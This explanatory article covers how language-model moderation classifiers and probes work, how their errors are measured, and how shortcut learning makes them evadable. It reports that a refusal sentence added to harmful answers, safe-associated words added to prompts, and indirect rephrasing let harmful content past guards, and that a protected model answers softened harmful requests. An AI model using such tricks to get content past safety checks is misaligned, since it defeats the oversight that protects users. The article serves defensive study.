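# Why moderation classifiers built from language models can be attacked with language and miss new phrasings

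## What a moderation classifier is and how it decides

A moderation classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. Companies that build products on language models use these classifiers to check requests to, or answers from, the model that answers the user (the protected model), and they block the ones the classifier flags. They do this because training a language model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Most moderation classifiers are also language models, trained on labelled examples of past requests and answers, and the text they read may come from the person they are meant to stop.

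Automatic text filtering is much older than chatbots. By the late 1990s researchers had built spam filters that learned from e-mails people had marked as junk, and spammers soon began misspelling the words that gave them away. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity, insults and threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft later offered their own moderation services. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave several reasons why these tools were poorly suited to chatbots. None of them treated checking the user's message and checking the chatbot's answer as different tasks, each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not retrain them, and they ran on small models. The team, at Meta, instead fine-tuned a general language model, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples of a single task. Classifiers of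 this type are called guard models. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in 2025. Guard models in use in 2026 include Llama Guard 4, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, all of which appear in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA.

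### One message, two checks

In a mild example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. The product first sends the question to Llama Guard. The question fits none of Llama Guard's categories of harm, so Llama Guard labels it "safe" and the product passes it to the protected model. The protected model replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The product runs Llama Guard again, this time with an instruction to assess the answer, and Llama Guard returns "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning. The product can then withhold the answer and show a refusal.

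The question looked harmless, so a product that checked only requests would have let the whole exchange through. Some products do check only requests or only responses. Artificial Analysis points out that stopping a message at the input saves the cost of running the protected model.

Chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it, so if a classifier needs the complete text, the user either has to wait or sees the opening lines before they are checked. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes a version of the Qwen3Guard classifier that labels every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. Designers also have to choose how much of the conversation to give the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that reads the answer together with the request, since some answers look innocent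 without the question.

### Four kinds of classifier

A guard model reads text and writes a verdict. The input to Llama Guard has four parts: a list of unsafe categories with a description of each, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, the conversation itself, and the output format. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories. Each word is a single token. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score between 0 and 1. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ.

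Small text detectors also read text but write none. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 7 billion for the original Llama Guard. Prompt Guard assigns an input to one or both of two classes, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's, for example from inside a web page the model is reading. Such detectors are appealing because they need little enough computation to run on everything.

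A judge is a general language model prompted with a question or a written policy and asked for a verdict. It needs no labelled examples, because the policy describes what to flag. Artificial Analysis wrote a one-page policy for its tests. It distinguishes requests for help with harm from "benign mention" of a sensitive topic in news, fiction or education, lists nine areas of harm, gives six worked examples and asks for a one-word label. It also forbids the model to follow any instructions inside the message, in case the text addresses the classifier itself. One of the models that received this policy, gpt-oss-safeguard, combines features of a guard model and a judge. OpenAI fine-tuned it for safety classification, but the developer supplies the policy when using it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model reasons from that policy to a verdict. A company can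 therefore change its rules by editing the policy, whereas a guard model with a fixed policy might need new training.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, a long list of numbers the model computes for every token, instead of the text itself. Since the model has to compute these numbers anyway, a probe adds little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, built for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. It gives a harm score after each token, and with 64 simultaneous users and an extra processor for the probe, it cut the system's output by 0.6%. At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in long sessions of agent work, while the general model Kimi K3, used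 as a judge, detected 72.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had trained on about a million labelled passages of the same sort. On short isolated requests, the three judges in the study did better than the probe when the team allowed only few false alarms.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

Training a guard model, small detector or probe requires labelled texts. For Llama Guard, Meta's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million samples, and language models wrote and labelled many of them.

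The training itself is easiest to follow in a probe. For each example the probe computes a raw number $s$, and the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to reduce the loss

$$\ell(s, y) = -y \log \sigma(s) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s)),$$

where $y$ is 1 for an example labelled harmful and 0 for one labelled harmless. A harmful example with a score of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss. With a score of 0.01 it adds about 4.6, so the parameters move until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. Fine-tuning a guard model comes to much the same thing, except that the training raises the probability of the correct label word. The formula contains no definition of harm. Any feature of the text that separates the two piles of examples will lower the loss, whether or not it has anything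 to do with what makes a text harmful.

The product flags a text if $\sigma(s) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. Lowering $\tau$ catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so the choice depends on how much each kind of error matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on data kept out of training. They gave wrongly flagging ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missing an attack a weight of 5, because attacks are rare and ordinary requests are common. They gave a weight of only 2 to wrongly flagging "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how a well-known security breach of 2017 happened.

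The mix of training examples also affects which texts a classifier labels unsafe. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the resulting model became more permissive and relabelled some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. Two companies with the same policy and threshold can therefore block different texts if their classifiers were trained on different mixes.

### Counting the errors

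A miss, or false negative, is harmful text that the classifier lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless text that it flags. Four rates follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. A recall of 90% means that it misses 10%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
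- F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either of them is low.

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, and the choice to count it as safe or unsafe can greatly change the model's measured recall and precision. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version on 79,331 texts. Counting "controversial" as safe gave a recall of 46.75% and a precision of 89.12%. Counting it as unsafe, with the model's outputs unchanged, raised recall to 83.97% and cut precision to 68.79%. This moved the model from tenth to first among 14 classifiers ranked by recall.

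F1 depends on how much of the test set is harmful, which matters when comparing published results. One test set in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) is 97% malicious, so a classifier that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.985 on it.

The last common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. But products run at one threshold, usually a strict one, where a classifier with an excellent AUROC can still miss much of the harmful text.

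An invented example shows why. Suppose that 98% of harmless texts score 0.1 and the other 2%, perhaps questions from security students, score 0.9. Half of the harmful texts score 0.95 and half score 0.8. The harmful texts at 0.95 outrank every harmless text and those at 0.8 outrank 98% of them, so the AUROC is 0.99. If the company tolerates a false-positive rate of at most 1%, it has to set the threshold above 0.9, and the half of the harmful texts that score 0.8 pass. The harmless texts that score 0.9 lower the AUROC by only 0.01, but they determine how low the threshold can be.

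A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful requests at the threshold it uses. Alfano and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity. The stricter of their two settings was calibrated to flag 1% of harmless sessions in earlier data. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.962, but at this setting its recall was 67.6%, so it missed about a third of the harmful requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.953 and a recall of 52.7%, so it missed nearly half. Part of the difference in recall comes from where the thresholds fell, because the judge flagged only 0.13% of the harmless requests in this test and the probe flagged 2%.

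AUROC can also barely change while a deployed classifier starts making many more errors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same because the ranking is unchanged, but many harmless texts can cross the threshold.

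### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 900 harmful requests and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged requests are harmful, a precision of about 8%, so more than nine in ten of the requests the service blocks are harmless.

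Benchmarks obscure this effect because they contain so much harmful text. In the set that Harsh and colleagues assembled, 54.7% of the texts are unsafe, and the classifier from the table would have a precision of 99%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts of which about 7% are toxic, its precision would be 87%. The same classifier would have an F1 of 0.94 on Harsh and colleagues' set and 0.15 on the service's own traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed on only one class of text, so they vary much less with the share of harmful text, provided that the texts within each class are of the same kind.

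This arithmetic is why companies set such strict thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. In the worked example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would cut false alarms to 999 and raise precision to 47% if recall stayed at 90%. Recall usually falls, however, because a stricter threshold lets more harmful text through.

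Some systems ease the tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms by giving some flagged requests a second check. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on their probe's score. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests going to the judge, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or the judge alone, though the error bars were wide.

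### Shortcuts, shifts and attackers

These rates are measured on a particular collection of text and can fail to hold elsewhere, partly because of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing when the shapes were in other places. It had learned the positions, which predicted the training labels just as well as the shapes did. A moderation classifier might similarly rely on a word that happens to occur mostly in the harmful examples.

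Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it classifies in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that along with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Testing on more scans from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because this shortcut still worked there. Shift also makes classifiers that have learned no obvious shortcut less accurate, because they have not been trained on examples of the new kind.

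Moderation classifiers can miss far more harmful text when it differs from their training data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports that the small detector DeBERTa-v3 had a recall of 0.955 on test data that resembled its training data and 0.479 on a second collection. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts padded with whole code repositories. An attention probe, one standard design, missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. A simpler probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. It failed on the long ones because a few harmful sentences barely move an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The team's own design, which takes the highest score in any short stretch of text, missed only 3% of the long attacks.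 However, it still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 9% of the originals.

An adaptive attacker, who changes the text in response to what the classifier does, is a harder problem than ordinary shifts in what users write. Programmers who paste long files into a chatbot aren't trying to evade the classifier, so its error rate on such prompts is a fair guide to how often it will fail on them next month. An adaptive attacker searches for the errors. If a classifier misses 1% of attack wordings, someone who tries 100 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Anyone who finds one can reuse it and share it.

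Attackers who learn from each reply need fewer tries than those who search blindly. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that reads the target's responses and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Against Beam, with its defences held fixed, it achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each and 84% within 256. PAIR, an older automated method, needed 131 queries to reach half and achieved only 54% within 256.

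Tests on recorded attacks do not include this search. When the same team replayed attacks from Shade, an attacking agent made by the security firm Gray Swan, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56% once the probe was in place. Shade had received no feedback from the probe, so the figure measures how well the probe recognises attacks that were not aimed at it. But 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test still had at least one successful attack that the probe did not flag, and one is enough for an attacker who wants that behaviour.

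## Word cues a guard picks up from its training data

Like the pictures of stars and moons, training data for moderation classifiers contains cues that predict the labels, often common words or stock phrases. Two studies each counted such a cue in the training data and traced wrong verdicts to it. One examined a cue in requests, and the other a cue in answers. Both focus on WildGuard because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data, so anyone can count the words in it.

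### Questions and commands

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items, most of them written by language models. The team wanted a guard that would not flag prompts just for containing alarming words, so it had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look harmful. The instruction gave one example, "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", and GPT-4 seems to have copied its question form as well as its idea. All eight harmless prompts that the team prints as samples are questions.

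Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, pointed out that harmless prompts in this set tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands, such as an order to write a blog post that shames a teenager. People can ask for harmful things in a question and harmless things in a command, but in this data the form of the sentence helps to predict the label. To find the words that give the label away, the team used a statistic called local mutual information (LMI):

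$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the share of all examples that contain the word $w$ and have the label $y$, $p(y)$ is the share of all examples with that label, and $p(y\mid w)$ is the share of examples containing the word that have the label. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common than usual among examples with the word, and zero if the word makes no difference. The factor in front gives more weight to common words.

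Suppose a training set has 10,000 prompts, half of them safe. One word appears in 2,000 prompts, and 1,800 of those are safe. With natural logarithms, its LMI for the label "safe" is $0.18 \times \log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.106. Another word appears in only 10 prompts, all of them safe. It predicts the label perfectly in this set, but its LMI is $0.001 \times \log 2$, or about 0.0007.

LMI is a useful guide to shortcuts because it is closely related to the training loss. A classifier that has learned nothing gives each of the 2,000 prompts with the common word a score of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693. If it learns only to score these prompts at 0.1, their average loss falls to 0.325. This lowers the average loss over all 10,000 prompts by 0.074, which equals the sum of the word's LMI for "safe" (0.106) and for "harmful" (−0.032). Learning the rare word could barely lower the loss, so training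 has little effect on how the classifier treats it.

In WildGuard's training set, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt are the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". The strongest signs of a harmful prompt include "Write", "Create" and "Generate", but also "the", "of" and "to". These last three common words probably rank high because the harmful prompts are detailed written instructions, which use them often.

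### From word counts to verdicts

A correlation in the training data does not prove that the guard uses it. To test this, Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words with the highest LMI for "harmful", drew between 1 and 100 of them at random and combined them into meaningless lists. The lists contained no request, so the team counted any rejection as an error. WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard model from NVIDIA, generally rejected these lists more often as they grew longer, and more often than lists of random words. Some of the 100 words, such as "controversial", are themselves negative, so the effect does not come entirely from words like "of".

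The team also appended words associated with safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. WildGuard then accepted as many as 20 of them and NemoGuard as many as 135. Based on the models' recall on OR-Bench, WildGuard would have accepted about 5 without the added words and NemoGuard about 40. The words therefore account for roughly 15 extra misses by WildGuard (2% of the prompts) and 95 by NemoGuard (14%). The effect on WildGuard is small, considering that its word list came from its own training data.

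Real prompts are not lists of words, so the team also looked at more realistic text. In WildGuard's training set, an average of 33.0% of the words in a safe prompt are on the safe-associated list and 16.5% are on the harm-associated list. In five of six benchmarks, harmless prompts instead contain more harm-associated words than safe-associated ones.

| Benchmark | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Harm-associated words in harmless prompts | WildGuard's precision | Harmless prompts flagged (approximate) |
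|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 1% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 31% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 75% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 45% |

Tasawong and colleagues compare precision across the benchmarks, but precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts in each one. The last column avoids this problem and is calculated from WildGuard's precision and recall and the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each benchmark. WildGuard tends to flag more harmless prompts in benchmarks where harm-associated words are more common, as the keyword explanation predicts.

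Six benchmarks are not many, though, and they differ in other ways. OR-Bench includes its harmless prompts because they sound harmful, so a guard could wrongly flag them for their topic as well as their wording. XSTest consists of short prompts designed to expose overcautious models, and Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's categories. WildGuardTest does not fit the pattern. Its harmless prompts contain many harm-associated words, yet WildGuard flags only about 6% of them, perhaps because the team made this test set the same way as the training set.

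### Subtracting the influence of words

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on these words without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and ran WildGuard on the result. The output served as an estimate of what the words contribute on their own, and the team subtracted part of it from the original output:

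$$f_{\text{corrected}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\lambda\, f(X_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Here $f$ is the guard's score before conversion to a probability, $\lambda$ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

With $\alpha$ at 1 and the correction aimed at harm-associated words, average precision over the six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. F1 rose only from 79.6% to 80.2%. Aiming the correction at safe-associated words instead raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%.

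The correction reduces false alarms but can also make the guard miss harmful prompts, because harm-associated words also occur in those prompts and help the guard flag them. For example, a guard might flag any prompt with a raw score above 0. Three prompts each score 3.0 when shuffled, and the correction subtracts 30% of that, or 0.9, from their original scores. A harmless command drops from 0.5 to −0.4 and now passes. A subtly worded harmful request drops from 0.7 to −0.2 and also passes. A blatantly harmful request drops from 4.0 to 3.1 and is still flagged.

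The correction removes some evidence without adding better evidence, so it cannot separate the harmless command from the subtle harmful request. It works much like a higher threshold for prompts with many harm-associated words. Because shuffling keeps the meaning of individual words, the correction also subtracts some legitimate evidence of harm. Tasawong and colleagues concluded that developers should deal with shortcuts during training, through more varied data and better learning methods.

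### Refusals as a sign of safety

Those experiments covered only requests. In answers, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a cue with a much larger effect on WildGuard. To learn to check answers, a guard needs examples of both harmful and harmless replies to harmful prompts. Rao and colleagues produced these by sending prompts to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. They published the results in WildGuardMix, which combines WildGuard's training and test data. Feng and colleagues counted the labels on its 21,286 answers to harmful prompts:

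| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,651 | 0 |
| Other answers | 2,294 | 8,341 |

The labels are reasonable, since a plain refusal does no harm. But an answer can contain both a refusal sentence and harmful content, and no example labelled as a refusal contains both. This is partly by definition, because Rao and colleagues counted an answer that first refuses and then complies as compliance. They also had GPT-4 write answers that open with a warning and then help, but mostly in reply to harmless requests, so these did little to break the link between cautious language and the unharmful label.

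LMI can measure the strength of this cue if we treat "the answer is a refusal" as a word. Its LMI for the label "unharmful" is $0.500 \times \log(1/0.608)$, or about 0.249, more than twice the value for the invented word that appeared in a fifth of all prompts. GR-Train, the training set of a guard model called GuardReasoner, is almost as one-sided. Only 114 of its 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts have the label "harmful".

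To test whether guards had learned the cue, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal sentence to each of the 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest and changed nothing else. They tried three refusal sentences and, as a control, three that weren't refusals, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France. An answer counted as lost if the guard caught the original but missed it with at least one of the three sentences added. The table shows results with the sentence added at the start, and each rate is a share of all the harmful answers.

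| Guard model | Originally caught | Lost with a refusal sentence | Lost with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
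| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Adding a refusal sentence to harmful answers made WildGuard miss more than half of those it had originally caught. Even a control sentence that mentioned safety considerations had almost no effect. When the refusal sentence was placed elsewhere in the answer, WildGuard still stopped flagging about 19% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest and more than half of those in a second test set.

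The two Nemotron guards, both from NVIDIA, lost about 5%, little more than they lost with control sentences. Their training data came from Aegis 2.0, a dataset that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aegis2.0*. Refusals count as safe there too, but the safe answers are more varied. The team had a language model write 5,200 replies to harmful prompts, in which it refused outright, offered other help, explained the possible consequences, taught something relevant or steered the conversation to a safer topic. A refusal phrase may still predict the label very well, but it appears in a smaller share of the safe answers, so its LMI is lower and learning it reduces the training loss by less.

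This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the guards differ in more than their training answers and Feng and colleagues did not retrain WildGuard on a more varied set. NemoGuard, which was also trained on Aegis 2.0, was the guard that accepted many more harmful prompts after Tasawong and colleagues added words associated with safe prompts. Varied training answers may therefore weaken a cue in answers without weakening cues in prompts.

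Model size also matters. Feng and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Averaged over two test sets and three positions of the sentence, the drop in harmful answers caught was 6.3 to 7.5 percentage points larger for the smaller versions. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general models to judge pairs of identical answers, one with an apology added at the start. Most models tended to call the apologetic copy safer, and GPT-4 Turbo almost always did. The larger models were not consistently more reliable in this test. Because these were general models rather than guards trained on WildGuardMix, the association between apology and safety probably has sources beyond that dataset.

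### Deleting the shortcut from the network

Feng and colleagues also looked for a way to repair existing guards without retraining them. A language model's attention heads move information between tokens, and its neurons process the information at each token. The team gave every head and neuron a switch and searched for a small group responsible for the shortcut. For most guards, they used 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and 150 ordinary answers.

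The search leaves the guard's parameters alone and adjusts only the switches $M$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}(M) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}(1-M) + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is low if the components that stay on reproduce the guard's normal output on the ordinary answers. The second is low if the "off" components alone would reproduce the wrong verdicts. The third keeps the "off" group small. The team then permanently disabled that group by setting its weights to zero. The group made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

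Adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers made the seven guards other than the Nemotron models miss an average of 16.4% of them before the repair and 3.4% after it. Control sentences had made the same guards miss an average of 4.2% before the repair. WildGuard's rate with refusal sentences fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while the two GuardReasoner models improved least, to 11.7% and 8.5%. The repair also worked on BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the search, where the average fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The guards that report whether an answer is a refusal still did so almost as well as before.

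On the unaltered WildGuardTest answers, the repaired guards flagged more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, while precision fell from about 80% to 74%, judging by the published figures, so average F1 barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a general shift towards flagging, which was much clearer for the Llama Guard models than for Qwen3Guard 8B, whose precision stayed about the same. The team also tested the repaired guards with the same three refusal sentences it had used in the search, so the results do not show how the guards would fare against an adaptive attacker.

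### Probes as keyword counters

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a probe can depend heavily on keywords, even though it reads activations rather than text. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But naive Bayes, a simple method that only counts words and short word sequences, was more than 95% accurate on most of the same pairs of collections. The probes identified between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from other collections.

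The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts to remove the instructional phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore the phrasing of instructions in the harmful collections, which is one reason a harmful request phrased indirectly may get through.

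The harmless training prompts in this experiment were ordinary instructions on everyday subjects, so a probe could easily separate the two collections without learning anything about intent. The result doesn't show that probes in general can do no better.

*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports an even larger drop. After its authors removed the most predictive words from the prompts, the AUROC of probes on several language models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far worse than chance and means that the remaining text led the probes to rank most harmful prompts below most harmless ones.

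A shortcut can also be a feature such as text length or position in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that these two features were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test for detecting prompt injections. They reduced the problem by training on matched pairs, in which the same conversation appears with and without an injection. For specialist vocabulary, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trains the probe to use evidence from several parts of a text, so that one sensitive biological term is less likely to trigger it.

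### How much meaning the classifiers pick up

Moderation classifiers do more than match keywords, and some of the clearest evidence comes from XSTest. On average, 36.2% of the words in its harmful prompts are on WildGuard's safe-associated list and only 13.5% are on the harm-associated list. A classifier that only compared the two counts would let most of these prompts through, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

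Probes also pick up more than words when the test separates wording from harm. XSTest pairs each type of harmless prompt with harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with a question about killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on some types of XSTest prompt and tested them on the others. The probes had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93 on four language models, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

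The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, where their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. Automated moderation produced the labels in OR-Bench, so some of the apparent errors could be labeling mistakes.

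The refusal shortcut depends partly on meaning too. Feng and colleagues broke two of their refusal sentences into fragments and tested each on WildGuard. A fragment of the first sentence that expressed no refusal had no effect, which suggests that WildGuard isn't simply counting individual words. The opening words alone made WildGuard miss 4.6% of the harmful answers, a longer fragment 10.0%, and the whole sentence 21.4%. With the second sentence, the rate rose from 7.1% for the opening to 37.7% for the whole.

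Exact wording still matters. The team took its main refusal sentences from the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix, so a longer fragment is also a closer match to text that WildGuard was trained on. When it tried six complete refusals that mean much the same thing, the share of harmful answers lost ranged from 7% to 38%. A range that wide would be surprising if WildGuard responded only to meaning.

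The guard also doesn't simply mistake the whole answer for a refusal. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard give a separate verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. Feng and colleagues found that when a refusal sentence misled the guard about harm, the refusal verdict also changed in 62% of cases for WildGuard, but in only 19% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

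## One request in three wordings: why indirect phrasing gets through

Rephrasing a request can change a guard's verdict while the harmful content stays the same, much as adding a refusal sentence to an answer can. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests. Moderation classifiers flagged far fewer of the indirect versions than of the others, even though the protected model gave harmful answers to far more of them.

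### Three versions of each request

The requests came from three public collections: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. A language model, Claude Opus 5, decided which of the three versions the original wording already matched, and wrote the other two. An invented harmless example shows the idea:

- Indirect: "How do people usually wrap up an evening at a work event when they have an early start?"
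- Direct: "How can I leave my boss's party early?"
- Blunt: "Give me a lie that will get me out of my boss's dull party."

The indirect versions could also use a hypothetical, a fictional frame or a pretext. Two judge models checked that each new version asked for the same thing as the original, in the same detail, and scored from 1 to 10 how openly it stated its aim. Karne accepted a set of three only if both judges agreed that the intent was unchanged and the average score rose by at least two points at each step.

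Two people then checked 100 of the sets. One judged that all three versions had the same intent in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They rated the indirect version least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, respectively. They often ranked the direct version as blunter than the blunt one, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable than the one between direct and blunt. The indirect versions were the longest and the direct ones the shortest, so length doesn't explain the results that follow.

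The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted the request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version.

### Recall on the requests the model answers

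To compare classifiers fairly, Karne ran each one on the same 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. Karne then kept each threshold fixed for all three wordings.

Ordinary recall counts every harmful request equally, but flagging a request prevents no harm if the protected model would refuse it anyway. Karne therefore measured recall separately on the requests that Gemma answered and those it refused. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the 647 blunt requests, but Gemma refused 635 of them itself. Among the requests that Gemma answered, Llama Guard 3 caught 6 of the 12 blunt ones and about 14 of the 340 indirect ones.

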